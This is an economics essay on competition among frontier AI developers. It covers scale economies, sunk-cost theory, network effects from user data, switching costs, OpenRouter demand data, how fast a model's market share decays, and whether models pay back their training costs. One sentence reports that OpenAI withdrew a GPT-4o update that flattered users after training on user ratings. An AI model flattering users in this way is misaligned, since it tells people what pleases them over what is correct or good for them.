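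The advantage also shrinks as firms grow. Going from $80 billion to $160 billion in sales would save Alder only another 6.25 cents per dollar of sales. Research spending is fixed only in the sense that it doesn't depend on the number of customers. If Alder responds to its success at $80 billion in sales by raising its research budget to $40 billion, it will have a better model but will again spend 50 cents per dollar of sales on research.

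AI developers also benefit from economies of scope, which means that making several products together costs less than making them separately. Korinek and Vipra note that one model can correct a text, plan a holiday, find errors in code and give health advice. Its developer can earn back the training costs from all of these uses, whereas a firm that trained a model only for health advice would have to recover the whole cost from patients and hospitals.

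### When buyers reward quality

A small difference in quality can matter a lot to a buyer. If a task requires 100 steps in a row without an error, an AI agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes it in 37 percent of attempts, while one that is right 98 percent of the time finishes it in only 13 percent. A company automating such a task might pay several times as much for the better agent, even though the two would look almost equally good in a short conversation.

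The economist John Sutton analyzed how this kind of demand affects an industry, most fully in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Sutton calls it exogenous when technology determines the amount, as with the price of the smallest efficient factory, and endogenous when firms choose the amount themselves, usually by spending on research or advertising to make buyers prefer their product.

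As sales grow, the number of firms a market can hold depends on whether each firm's required spending is fixed or rises with the market. Suppose that firms keep half of their sales after paying to serve customers, divide the market equally, and enter until no profit is left. If entry costs a fixed $1 billion, a market with $20 billion in sales has room for ten firms and one with $80 billion has room for forty. If each firm must instead spend 10 percent of the whole market's sales to keep its product among the best, both markets have room for only five.

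| Yearly sales in the market | Firms if entry costs $1 billion | Spending per firm if quality decides | Firms if quality decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 10 | $2 billion | 5 |
| $80 billion | 40 | $8 billion | 5 |

In the second case, the larger market has the same five firms, each spending four times as much. The required spending grows with the market because the reward for having a better product also grows. If a somewhat better product attracts a tenth of all buyers, it is worth four times as much when the market is four times as large. A firm that keeps its old budget falls behind and loses its customers. Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink industries in six countries and found that large markets stayed concentrated where firms competed through heavy advertising.

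Sutton's theory can explain rising AI budgets even if no developer expects to become a monopolist. Developers could be spending more because they expect a much larger market. Under the theory, budgets also have a limit, because spending per firm stops rising when the market stops growing.

The theory applies only if most buyers agree on which product is better and firms can improve quality mainly through fixed spending. AI partly meets each condition. Buyers generally want more capable models, but they use them for different things, and no model is best at everything. In Artificial Analysis's October results, six models from five companies each led at least one of the nine tests. Training is a fixed cost, but much of Claude Opus 5.5's quality comes from compute that must be paid for on each task. The market therefore has room for more firms than it would if AI fully met both conditions.

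An early leader can also keep its market share long after its lead in quality has shrunk. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together received 69 percent of spending on generative AI models, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra's paper. By September 2024 the best models were very close in quality, but OpenAI still had a clear lead in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its first-mover status. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much buyers will pay for a small edge in quality.

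### Why several developers survive

Korinek and Vipra expect these cost structures to push the market toward a few firms, and perhaps toward one. A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Developers' high fixed costs and low costs per use point toward natural monopoly, but many industries with several competitors have similar costs. Korinek and Vipra put more weight on how fast the fixed costs are growing, because this growth reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. They say this creates a "growing force towards natural monopoly".

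At the growth rate they cite, that force would be strong. If fixed costs tripled every year, a market of constant size with room for ten developers would have room for three after one year and one after two. But the market isn't constant, and if sales also tripled every year, all ten would stay in business. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits will grow faster.

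They also report strong evidence of competition. Their first draft, from September 2023, described GPT-4 as well ahead. A year later, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. In a ranking based on users' blind comparisons, the top model had only a 52 percent chance of beating the second and a 57 percent chance of beating the fifth. Every developer in the top five had released or updated its model within the previous three months. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 18 months, and many observers thought developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

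Korinek and Vipra compare this pricing to Bertrand competition, in which firms with nearly identical products undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of one more sale. Customers benefit, but the situation isn't stable, because a price that covers only the cost of serving customers leaves nothing to pay for training, and every developer loses money. According to Korinek and Vipra, digital platforms went through a similar period. Many firms entered and lost money for years, most eventually gave up, and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. The fierce competition of 2024 could likewise be an early stage of concentration, so it doesn't refute their argument.

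Some developers gave up competing at the frontier. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI, under a licensing deal worth $650 million. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the rising cost of competing played an important role in all three deals.

More than two years later, the market is still far from a monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in Artificial Analysis' October results, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 46. The cost structure hasn't yet driven most of these firms out of the market, for several reasons.

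Some firms can keep training frontier models without making money from them. Google and Meta can pay for training with advertising revenue. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta could give its earlier Llama models away because it earned its money elsewhere. Investors have similarly supported OpenAI. A firm whose owners will cover its losses can stay in a market where it can't recover its fixed costs, but only as long as the owners are willing.

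Renting computing power also lowers the barrier to entry, because a developer doesn't have to raise $50 billion for a data center before it trains anything. It pays the cloud company's margin instead, and may have to sign a long contract. The cloud company can recover the cost of the data center from many tenants, so some of the economies of scale go to the cloud company, and competing developers that rent from it can share them.

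Developers can also survive by aiming below the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compares two small models with the same overall score. Muse Ember costs $0.14 per task and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.41. Customers with simple, repetitive work may care much more about that price difference than about the 22 points by which both models trail the leader. This part of the market costs less to enter but exposes firms more directly to the price competition that Korinek and Vipra describe.

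The market is therefore under pressure to concentrate, but not necessarily into a single firm. Forty frontier developers are very unlikely, but four or five would be consistent with everything above. People who argue that no firm can risk falling behind usually assume that only one can win.

### Meta's return to the frontier

Meta is a good test of premise 2 because it has plenty of money and started behind its competitors. Its first Llama model was clearly below the frontier when it came out in February 2023. By September 2024, Llama 3.1 was fifth in the ranking Korinek and Vipra used. Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, although Meta was already one of the world's largest buyers of chips.

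Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by rebuilding the company's whole AI effort. Meta invested about $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory, and paid very large sums to recruit researchers. 刘 reports that Zuckerberg offered at the start to write a check for "one or two hundred billion dollars" without knowing whether the plan would work, and that this made Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, very nervous.

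Meta unveiled two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12, 2026. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta trained them at Prometheus, a data center that draws about a gigawatt, and that Wang called them "true frontier models". Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the pair as "the next step on our scaling ladder", so the company expects more compute to bring further gains.

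Early tests supported Wang. On the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, Muse Wonder Full came within two points of the leader and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, with harder tests, and Muse Wonder did much worse. The table gives scores and, in brackets, the cost per task. All version 5 results are for the models' highest effort setting.

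| | Earlier version, mid-October | Version 5, October–November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 ($5.98) | 58 ($10.04) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 ($3.26) | 57 ($6.24) |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | no figure |
| Muse Wonder | 52 ($4.52) | 44 ($6.95) |

In version 5, Muse Wonder fell from six points behind the leader to fourteen. It also costs more than five times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 11 points higher. One possible reason for the drop is that 60 percent of version 5 depends on tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't prepare for as easily. Some early users had already complained that Muse Wonder was worse in practice than they expected from its scores, and one engineer who spent $200 trying it said that it didn't compare with the models from the two leading laboratories. Another possible reason is that Meta's model may be weaker at science, which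 makes up a quarter of the new version. Muse Wonder Full might do considerably better overall, since it had the best score on the professional documents test, one of the nine in version 5.

On this evidence, Meta is close to the frontier but not leading, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. Meta's spending made it competitive again within 14 months, which is impressive after Llama 4, but has not put it in first place, despite planned capital expenditure of about $140 billion this year. Google plans to spend even more and is also behind Anthropic and OpenAI, while Amazon, the largest spender, had no model in the top six. These comparisons are rough because capital expenditure pays for much besides a company's own training runs.

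Meta's accounts don't yet show whether the rebuilding was worth the price. Meta reported that revenue rose 26 percent in the third quarter while operating income fell 37 percent. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) attributes the weak profit to an $18 billion legal settlement with nearly all US states. Total costs rose by $20.9 billion from a year earlier, so the settlement, rather than AI spending, would explain most of the increase if Meta recorded all of it in that quarter.

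It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from compute, because Meta changed its researchers, management and data centers at the same time. Zuckerberg gives much of the credit to a small team of unusually strong people with a lot of computing power per person. If he is right, a rival with the same chips and a weaker team would have got less for its money, as Meta did with Llama 4.

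## User data, network effects and the cost of switching

Meta got back near the frontier in 14 months, so the cost of computing doesn't keep rich rivals away for long. A leading developer could still keep its lead if customers improved its product just by using it, or if they found it hard to leave. These effects work differently, and some would protect an AI developer much better than others, though people often call them all "network effects" or "lock-in".

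### Telephones, app stores, search engines and office software

A telephone network has a direct network effect, which means that each user gains when other people join. If the network grows from ten subscribers to a million, each subscriber can call 999,999 people instead of nine with the same telephone. A new network with better sound but no subscribers is useless, so everyone waits for others to switch first.

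An app store has an indirect network effect. When more people buy a phone, more companies write apps for it, and the extra apps make the phone more useful to all its owners. The effect is indirect because the benefit to owners comes through the apps.

A search engine improves through data feedback. If most people who search for "jaguar" click on the fifth result, the engine can show that result first to the next person. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) points out that an ordinary network effect depends on current users, while learning from data also draws on past users. A telephone network becomes worthless as soon as it loses its subscribers, but a search engine that loses its users still has the data from their clicks.

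Switching costs don't depend on other users. A drug company, for example, may have to test its office software and document that it works as required. If that takes three months, a rival's program has to be good enough to justify repeating the work. Switching costs help the supplier keep its existing customers, but give it no advantage with a company buying its first program.

### Learning from everyone and learning about one customer

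Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, worked out how much a head start in data is worth. (The published version, Hagiu and Wright (2023), appeared in the *RAND Journal of Economics*.) In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers in every period. A firm's product is worth s + f(N) to a customer. Here s is what the product would be worth without any customer data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has already served the market, and f(N) is the value of what it has learned. Either firm can sell below cost to win customers. The entrant wins if

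s(entrant) − s(incumbent) ≥ A(incumbent) − A(entrant)

where, for each firm,

A = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ f(N+1) + δ² f(N+2) + …]

A is a weighted average of what the firm's learning would be worth in each period if it won all the customers from now on. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later periods less weight. The firm with more data today therefore doesn't always win, because the outcome also depends on how much each firm can still learn.

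Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can, which is worth $10 per period to each customer. The entrant has no data and learns in equal steps, and δ is 0.9.

| What the entrant can learn | Extra value of s it needs to win |
|---|---|
| $10 worth, over ten periods | $4.14 |
| $10 worth, over two periods | $1.45 |
| $12 worth, over two periods | none (it could win with $0.26 less) |

In the bottom row, the entrant wins even though its product is worth $10 less on the first day. It charges a very low price to make up the difference, then earns the money back after it has learned more than the incumbent ever did. A firm with patient investors can in effect buy the data it lacks, and free chatbots may be partly an attempt to do that.

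The model distinguishes learning across users from learning within one user. Google Maps learns across users, since data on each driver's speed improves the traffic forecast for all the others. A smart thermostat learns mostly about one household. The condition for winning is the same in both cases, but the winner earns more when it learns across users. Customers who know that a product will adapt to them expect to be harder for rivals to win away later, so they demand a better price at the start.

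The leader is safest when it learns both from each customer's own use and from the use of all its customers together. Customers find it hard to leave a product that has adapted to them, so they care which product will be better in a few years. That depends on which product other people use. Customers who expect the others to stay with the incumbent will stay too, even if they would all be better off with the entrant. A network effect can therefore arise even when the product is free and nobody has signed a contract.

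### How user data can tip a market

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a gloomier conclusion. In their model, two firms take turns deciding how much to invest in quality, and the cost of raising quality by an amount x is

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

D is the firm's share of demand in the previous period, γ measures how difficult innovation is, and α measures how much user data helps. If α is 0.5 and the firms split the market 60 to 40, the second term is 0.2x for the larger firm and 0.3x for the smaller one. The larger firm can improve more cheaply, which brings it more customers and lowers its costs again. Given enough time, almost any initial gap in quality leads to one firm dominating the market.

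After that, innovation nearly stops. The smaller firm gives up because the leader could match any improvement at lower cost, and the leader then has little reason to improve either. The leader's data have become a barrier to entry, and they are harder to lose than know-how because a rival can hire away a firm's engineers without getting its users' data.

The result depends on the assumption that quality has no upper limit and that user data keep reducing the cost of improving it. Prüfer and Schottmüller say that if quality had a limit, the smaller firm would catch up as the leader approached it. Hagiu and Wright's model allows learning with or without a limit, but its firms compete on price and don't choose how much to invest in research, so it can't show innovation declining.

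The two papers also reach different conclusions about forcing a leader to share its data. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that sharing would stop the market from tipping. Hagiu and Wright warn that an entrant expecting to receive the leader's data has less reason to cut prices now to win customers, which can leave customers worse off.

Frontier AI doesn't look like a tipped market, because it has several strong developers and new models come out every few months. But it might still be at an early stage of tipping, so it helps to look at what developers learn from their users.

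### What developers learn from use

Hagiu lists several features that chatbot developers had added by early 2024 to collect users' opinions, such as thumbs-up buttons and requests to choose between two answers. This feedback shows what users like, which isn't always what is correct or good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, and said that a new training signal based on user ratings had contributed to the problem.

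Coding agents produce better data than agents for research or office work, where a user may never say whether a report was any good. An agent that changes a program leaves a record of each step, and the record may show whether the program then passed its tests and whether the user kept the change. An AI developer can turn a failed session into a reinforcement learning task and use the same tests to score new attempts.

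A model's developer can see what people do with the model's output only if it runs the application they use. When a programmer uses another company's coding application, that company sees which changes the programmer keeps, while the model's developer sees little more than the requests. This gives developers a reason to sell their own applications even when they earn more from supplying models for other companies' applications.

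More data helps less and less with common problems. Suppose Alder's coding agent runs a million sessions a day and Birch's runs 100,000, and each developer needs 100 examples of a failure to fix it.

| How often the failure occurs | Alder waits | Birch waits |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 sessions | about 14 minutes | about 2.4 hours |
| Once in 10,000 sessions | 1 day | 10 days |
| Once in a million sessions | 100 days | 1,000 days |

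Alder's tenfold advantage gives it almost no lead on the common failure, but a lead of nearly two and a half years on the rarest one. Whether the advantage matters depends on how much customers care about rare failures. Hagiu and Wright argue in *Is knowledge power?* that rare failures matter little for film recommendations and a great deal for self-driving cars. They may be becoming more important for AI agents, since one error can ruin a long task.

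But a developer can also get training data from sources other than its users. It can pay experts to write tasks and grade answers, or use its existing models to generate problems whose solutions a computer can check. It can also train a smaller model to imitate a rival's answers, a technique called distillation, and so copy some of what the rival learned from its users. In speech recognition, too, other data reduced the need for data from each customer. Nuance's Dragon software once had to learn each customer's voice, which made it harder for customers to switch. Then researchers used existing databases to train systems that worked for almost any speaker, and many companies began to offer speech recognition.

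A large stock of data may also be the wrong kind. Prüfer and Schottmüller worry that a firm dominating one market can use its data to take over a neighboring one, but Hagiu and Wright describe a case in which such data may not have helped. The startup x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI) made software that arranged meetings by email. Google had a huge store of emails and calendars, but x.ai's founder, Dennis Mortensen, said that Google had no useful data at all, because it had no record of how people respond to an automated assistant.

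Privacy terms limit learning too. Business customers don't want their documents to improve a model that competitors also use, and Hagiu notes that OpenAI and others offer companies separate, customized models to prevent this. These models weaken data feedback because the developer can't learn across customers, but each one still improves for the company that uses it, so the cost of switching stays the same or even rises.

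So far, having more users doesn't seem to have helped AI companies much in building better models. In May 2026 Claude had less than a quarter as many monthly users as ChatGPT, yet by December Anthropic's best model ranked above OpenAI's. User data might still have helped Anthropic if its customers do more coding, where each session provides more information. In that case, the type of use would matter more than the number of users.

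### Memory, office software and shared standards

Assistants now store facts about their users and refer back to old conversations. What an assistant learns about one user makes it harder for that user to leave, but it doesn't attract new users. For casual use, the effect is probably small. Hagiu and Wright point out that a thermostat learns a household's preferences quickly, which is one reason Nest, the first smart thermostat, now has serious competitors. An assistant can likewise learn a person's job and preferred style within weeks, and the user can ask it for a written summary to paste into a rival's product. Years of work on a long project would be harder to move.

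A company has more to move than an individual user, because it may have connected an assistant to its files, set rules for who can see what, and trained its staff. Hagiu doubts that a right to take its data along would be enough to make it easy for a company to switch from ChatGPT Enterprise to Anthropic's equivalent. The activity logs contain the provider's data as well as the customer's, so handing them to a competitor would give away both.

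Many offices get AI through software they already have, such as Microsoft's or Google's. The switching cost then protects the owner of the office software, which may not be the developer of the model. In September 2025 Microsoft began to offer Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's in its Copilot assistant, and customers could use them without moving their documents. Model developers seem to want that protection too. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched applications in November that compete with Google's and Microsoft's, and that OpenAI announced a place in ChatGPT for companies to store information about their business.

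Shared standards make switching between models easier. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, gives models a common way to connect to outside data and tools. A company that builds such a connection for one model can reuse much of it for another. This makes it easier for Anthropic's customers to leave, but it also encourages other firms to build connections that those customers can use.

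Ordinary network effects are weaker still. A chatbot doesn't become more useful to one person because others use it, except through the data they generate. An app store could change that. In January 2024, Hagiu thought OpenAI's new store for customized chatbots might give the company a network effect in addition to data feedback. ChatGPT's market share has fallen since. AI agents could create a new kind of indirect network effect if websites admit some agents and refuse others. Rike and Buchanan report that United Airlines and eBay are among the companies moving to block agents. If such companies later make exceptions only for the most popular assistants, having many users would be a bigger advantage than it is now.

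### Evidence from OpenRouter and Azure

Switching is easiest on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models in a common format. Developers can often move an application to another model by changing the line of code that names the model, so a leading company should have more trouble keeping its customers there than elsewhere. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) draws on daily usage figures collected from the site between January and April 2025.

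Customers took up new models quickly, with demand settling within a few weeks of a release, but they didn't always move to the best or cheapest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and, without its reasoning mode, scored 60.4 percent on a coding test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent, yet Claude remained ahead in usage. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because its model was at first available only in a free version with usage limits. Fradkin suggests that demand for Claude may have persisted because it was better in ways the test missed, because customers trusted the brand, or because programming tools worked better with it. Only the last is clearly a switching cost.

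*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to the end of 2025 and added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and had little effect on other developers' models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that most of the demand for the later Claude Opus 4.5 didn't come from Gemini's existing users.

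This seems hard to reconcile with how often the market leader changed. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic peaked at 50 percent early in 2025, Google's passed 40 percent around the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both after August. Growth in total traffic may explain much of this. Traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion over the three months Fradkin studied. A developer that had half of the traffic in January and kept all of it, but attracted nothing new, would have had a 10 percent share by April. Developers can therefore lose market share very quickly without losing customers, and an individual model version loses its share even faster.

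Price affects customers' choices less than one might expect. Models that anyone can download and run cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores, but their share of OpenRouter's traffic never rose above about 45 percent and had fallen back to 25 percent by December. Demirer and colleagues also compared companies that host the same downloadable model. A 10 percent lower price was associated with only about 11 percent more use, even though the model was identical and switching took almost no effort. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and the estimate covers only short-run responses, but the cheapest hosts should still have gained far more use if customers watched prices closely.

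The two datasets seem to conflict on whether customers use several models at once, which economists call multi-homing. Fradkin found that popular applications used a mix of models. For example, the coding tools Cline and Roo Code used Claude most but also sent a lot of work to Gemini and DeepSeek. On Azure, by contrast, slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, down from over three quarters two years earlier. Most of the firms that used several still gave one of them more than 90 percent of their work. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were mainly experimenting.

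Both findings can be true. Cline has many users who choose their own models, so the application's total can be mixed even if each person sticks to one. The Azure figures also count models instead of suppliers, and OpenAI's were the only widely used models there at the time, so a firm with two models may have bought both from OpenAI. A firm that used only GPT-4o on Azure could also have been buying Claude from Amazon, which the data wouldn't show. The figures are better evidence that firms settle on a favorite model than that they have a single supplier.

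### Application developers, enterprises and ordinary users

How much a switching cost deters a customer depends on what the customer would gain by moving. Suppose an application developer spends $1 million a month on a model, and testing a replacement costs $50,000. Moving to a rival that charges 20 percent less would save the developer $200,000 a month, so the switch would pay for itself in about eight days. The developer would stay only if it preferred its current model or hadn't noticed the saving.

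For a law firm with 200 staff, an AI assistant at $30 per person per month costs $72,000 a year. If changing supplier takes each person two days, at $400 a day, the switch costs $160,000. A 20 percent discount would save $14,400 a year, so the firm would need 11 years to recover the cost of switching. But if the rival's model saved each person one more hour a month, worth $50, the firm would gain $120,000 a year and recover the cost in 16 months. Enterprises' switching costs therefore give their current supplier good protection against a cheaper rival but fairly poor protection against one with a better model.

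Figures for 2026 suggest that business customers do move between AI suppliers. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported in August that data from Ramp, a payments company that tracks what US businesses buy, pointed to a change in the balance between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had lost ground earlier, and neither the loss nor the recovery fits a market where firms are locked in. However, *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it paid anything for AI during the month, as 55.9 percent did in September. A trial subscription for three people therefore counts as much as a contract for 3,000, and a firm can add one supplier without leaving another.

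Switching costs may matter more as the market matures. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65 percent in October, or about 22 percent a year at that pace. When spending is multiplying, every developer can grow by winning new customers. At 22 percent annual growth, a developer that wants to double its business sales in a year has to take most of the increase from its rivals.

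Ordinary users can switch most easily. Most have no contract and can try a second assistant in a minute, so they probably stay mainly out of habit. They can also keep the first assistant when they add another, which may be why ChatGPT's audience kept growing while its market share fell.

ChatGPT's large audience also brings in less money than its size suggests. Rike and Buchanan report that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and gets more than half of its revenue from enterprises. Consumers would then account for less than $5 billion, or at most about $4 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users over three months. OpenAI could try to earn more from them by raising prices or showing more ads, but users may not tolerate much of either when they can leave in a minute.

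## How fast a lead loses its value

Customers who can leave in a minute threaten a developer only if a competitor soon has a better model. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found that on OpenRouter, where switching is easiest, a frontier model loses half of its share of revenue within about twelve weeks and 96 percent within a year.

### What happens to a model after its release

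The study follows model versions, each defined as one set of trained parameters sold under one name, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet count separately. A version's quality doesn't change after release, so when a version loses value, it is almost always because customers can now buy something better.

Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings. They calculated each model version's revenue by multiplying its usage by its list price, then added test results from Artificial Analysis, which they put on a single scale of capability. A version counts as "frontier" if it was in the top tenth of available models when it first appeared. Sixty-two versions qualified and had at least 26 weeks of data.

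New models take a few weeks to gain customers, so the decline is measured from a version's fourth week. From then, the median frontier version loses half of its revenue share in 12 weeks and three quarters in 20. Developers keep serving old models long after those models have lost most of their value. They typically announce a retirement 11 months after release. By then the model's share is down to 2.5 percent of its peak, and 88 percent of the money it will ever make on the site has already come in.

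The decline is fastest in programming, which makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies. A frontier version's share of programming traffic halves in nine weeks, compared with 22 weeks for legal work and 29 for role-play. In translation, its share doesn't fall during the first year, partly because customers are still adopting the model for much of that time.

A version's share can fall sharply while its revenue barely changes, because OpenRouter is growing so fast. Suppose a version earns $1 million a week in a market of $10 million. A year later it earns $920,000, or 8 percent less, but the market has grown to $120 million, so the version's share has dropped from 10 percent to less than 0.8 percent. This is roughly what happened to the median frontier version that was still on sale after a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue has grown more slowly than OpenRouter's, and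 in a market growing at their pace, the same loss of share would have cut the median version's revenue by 67 to 78 percent.

### Who takes the lost share

When a model version loses share, about four fifths of that share goes to newer versions from other developers, according to Zhang and colleagues. Most of the rest goes to the same developer's newer versions, and price cuts on older models account for almost none of the loss.

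The calculation assumes that model versions at least 26 weeks old stay equally appealing if their prices don't change. If that group's share falls by 5 percent in a week, the alternatives must have improved by a corresponding amount, and the sales figures show which models gained.

The four fifths estimate is fairly uncertain, since it comes from only 28 versions and has a 95 percent interval of 63 to 112 percent. It can exceed 100 percent because other changes can raise a version's share. Using models at least a year old as the constant group lowers the estimate to 53 percent, though very few models were that old early in the data. If a developer's own models compete more closely with each other than with rivals' models, its own successors take about a third and rivals still take 79 percent.

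An older version's share falls by about 23 percent on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by about 21 percent in four-week periods without one. This comparison doesn't establish whether rival releases cause the decline, because comparable rivals appear more than once every two weeks, leaving very few periods without a release to use as a baseline.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't fit the average pattern. It had more than 80 percent of paid revenue in early 2025. Then its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out, and within four weeks the older model had only a quarter of that share left. Demirer and colleagues, too, found that the new model replaced the old one almost one for one. Their result is easier to reconcile with the four fifths if rivals gained share mainly by winning new business, as they can in a market growing this fast.

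### The decay formula

Zhang and colleagues derive the speed of the decline from a model of how customers choose:

yearly fall in share = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's own share of the market, and g is how much the best available capability grows in a year. The unit of capability is one standard deviation across the models on sale. They estimate θ at 2.74, which means that a model one standard deviation better than another, and otherwise the same, gets about 15 times the sales. The average frontier version has 1.6 percent of the market, which leaves 0.984 for everyone else, and the frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year. The result is

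2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78 log points a year

A fall of x log points leaves e^−x of the original amount, so a fall of 0.1 log points is a loss of about 10 percent, but a fall of 2.78 log points is a loss of about 94 percent.

The formula is fairly accurate on average. Measuring the share that went to all other products, without using θ or g, gives a loss of 2.56 log points, or 92 percent. Across twelve kinds of use, the measured decline is typically close to the prediction, though programming declines 38 percent faster than predicted and translation doesn't show the predicted decline. The estimate of θ is uncertain because it comes from comparing models that differ in many ways besides their test scores. It also fell from about 3.2 to 2.6 after May 2025, so customers may have become less sensitive to small differences in capability.

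### Models lose value faster than their developers

When a model becomes outdated, its developer still has the data, methods and staff that produced it, and can use them to build the next one. Zhang and colleagues looked at 47 cases in which a developer's own release clearly improved its position relative to the average of the five leading developers. The lead was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. They estimate that a developer's lead declines by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, far more slowly than that of a single model version.

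The table converts these rates into percentages. Its third and fourth rows apply the formula to a developer with 27 percent of the market, the average share of the three largest developers. A closed model is one whose parameters the developer keeps private.

| | Log points a year | Lost in a year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier version's revenue share, measured | 3.2 | 96% | 2.6 months |
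| Frontier version's share, by the formula | 2.78 | 94% | 3 months |
| Developer's share if it alone stops improving its models | 2.07 | 87% | 4 months |
| Developer's share if all closed-model developers stop | 0.53 | 41% | 16 months |
| Developer's lead in capability | 0.5–0.7 | 39–50% | 12–17 months |

The last row measures a gap in test scores and the others measure market shares, so comparing them requires converting the gap into sales. With θ at 2.74, a lead of 0.5 standard deviations gives a developer's model about 3.9 times the sales of an average rival's. If the lead shrinks by 0.6 log points over a year, to 0.27 standard deviations, the model's successor still gets about 2.1 times the sales of an average rival's. This ratio falls by about 46 percent, so the contrast between versions and developers also holds for sales.

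The rate for developers is much less certain than the rate for versions. One of the estimates behind it is 0.74, with a 90 percent interval from 0.17 to 1.42. A lead would halve in four years at the low end and in six months at the high end. The developer rate also describes developers that kept releasing models, so it doesn't measure how long a lead would last without further spending.

Anthropic's record on OpenRouter illustrates the difference. It had the highest revenue of any developer in 106 of 116 weeks, although the models earning it changed completely. Google passed 40 percent of the site's traffic in mid-2025, but Anthropic charges more for the same amount of text. Anthropic kept its position by replacing its models about as fast as rivals overtook them. Eight of the 30 frontier versions in this part of the data were Anthropic's, and the median one came out a week after a rival's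 frontier release.

All these figures describe customers who chose a marketplace built for switching between models. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data, and they probably switch more slowly. In a developer's own consumer products, users may leave the old model even faster, since the developer usually changes the default on release day. But those users stay with the same company. OpenAI can replace the model in ChatGPT several times a year without losing users, so how quickly users leave a model is a poor guide to how long they will stay with OpenAI.

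### Whether a model pays for itself

Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes a defense of the industry's losses by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Amodei's example, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 brought in $200 million. The model was profitable, and the company lost money only because it was already paying for a much more expensive successor. The defense depends on each model earning back its cost before it goes out of date.

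Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the market grows about as fast as the big developers' revenue, a version earns over its whole life what it would earn in six to eight months at its early rate of sales. If the developer keeps 60 cents of each dollar after paying to serve customers, a $1 billion training run needs sales of $2.6–3.1 billion a year, or $215–260 million a month, within a month of launch to recover its cost. A run costing $3.8 billion, as Korinek and Vipra's trend implies for 2026, needs $10–12 billion a year. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, so it could plausibly reach that with one model, but few other developers could.

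Some models earn back the cost of their final training run. For the ten closed versions with an estimated training cost, lifetime revenue after serving costs ranged from 0.1 to 28 times that cost, with a median of 2.6. But OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing in 2025 as on the final runs of the models they released that year. Amodei's defense is therefore reasonable if a model's cost means only its final run, but much weaker if it includes the research behind it.

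Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) reach a similar answer in *Can AI companies become profitable?* without using OpenRouter. They estimate that OpenAI took in $6 billion during the four months when GPT-5 was its flagship, from August to December 2025, and spent about $4 billion on computing to serve users. The resulting gross profit of $2 billion was less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. They say GPT-5 was the flagship so briefly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

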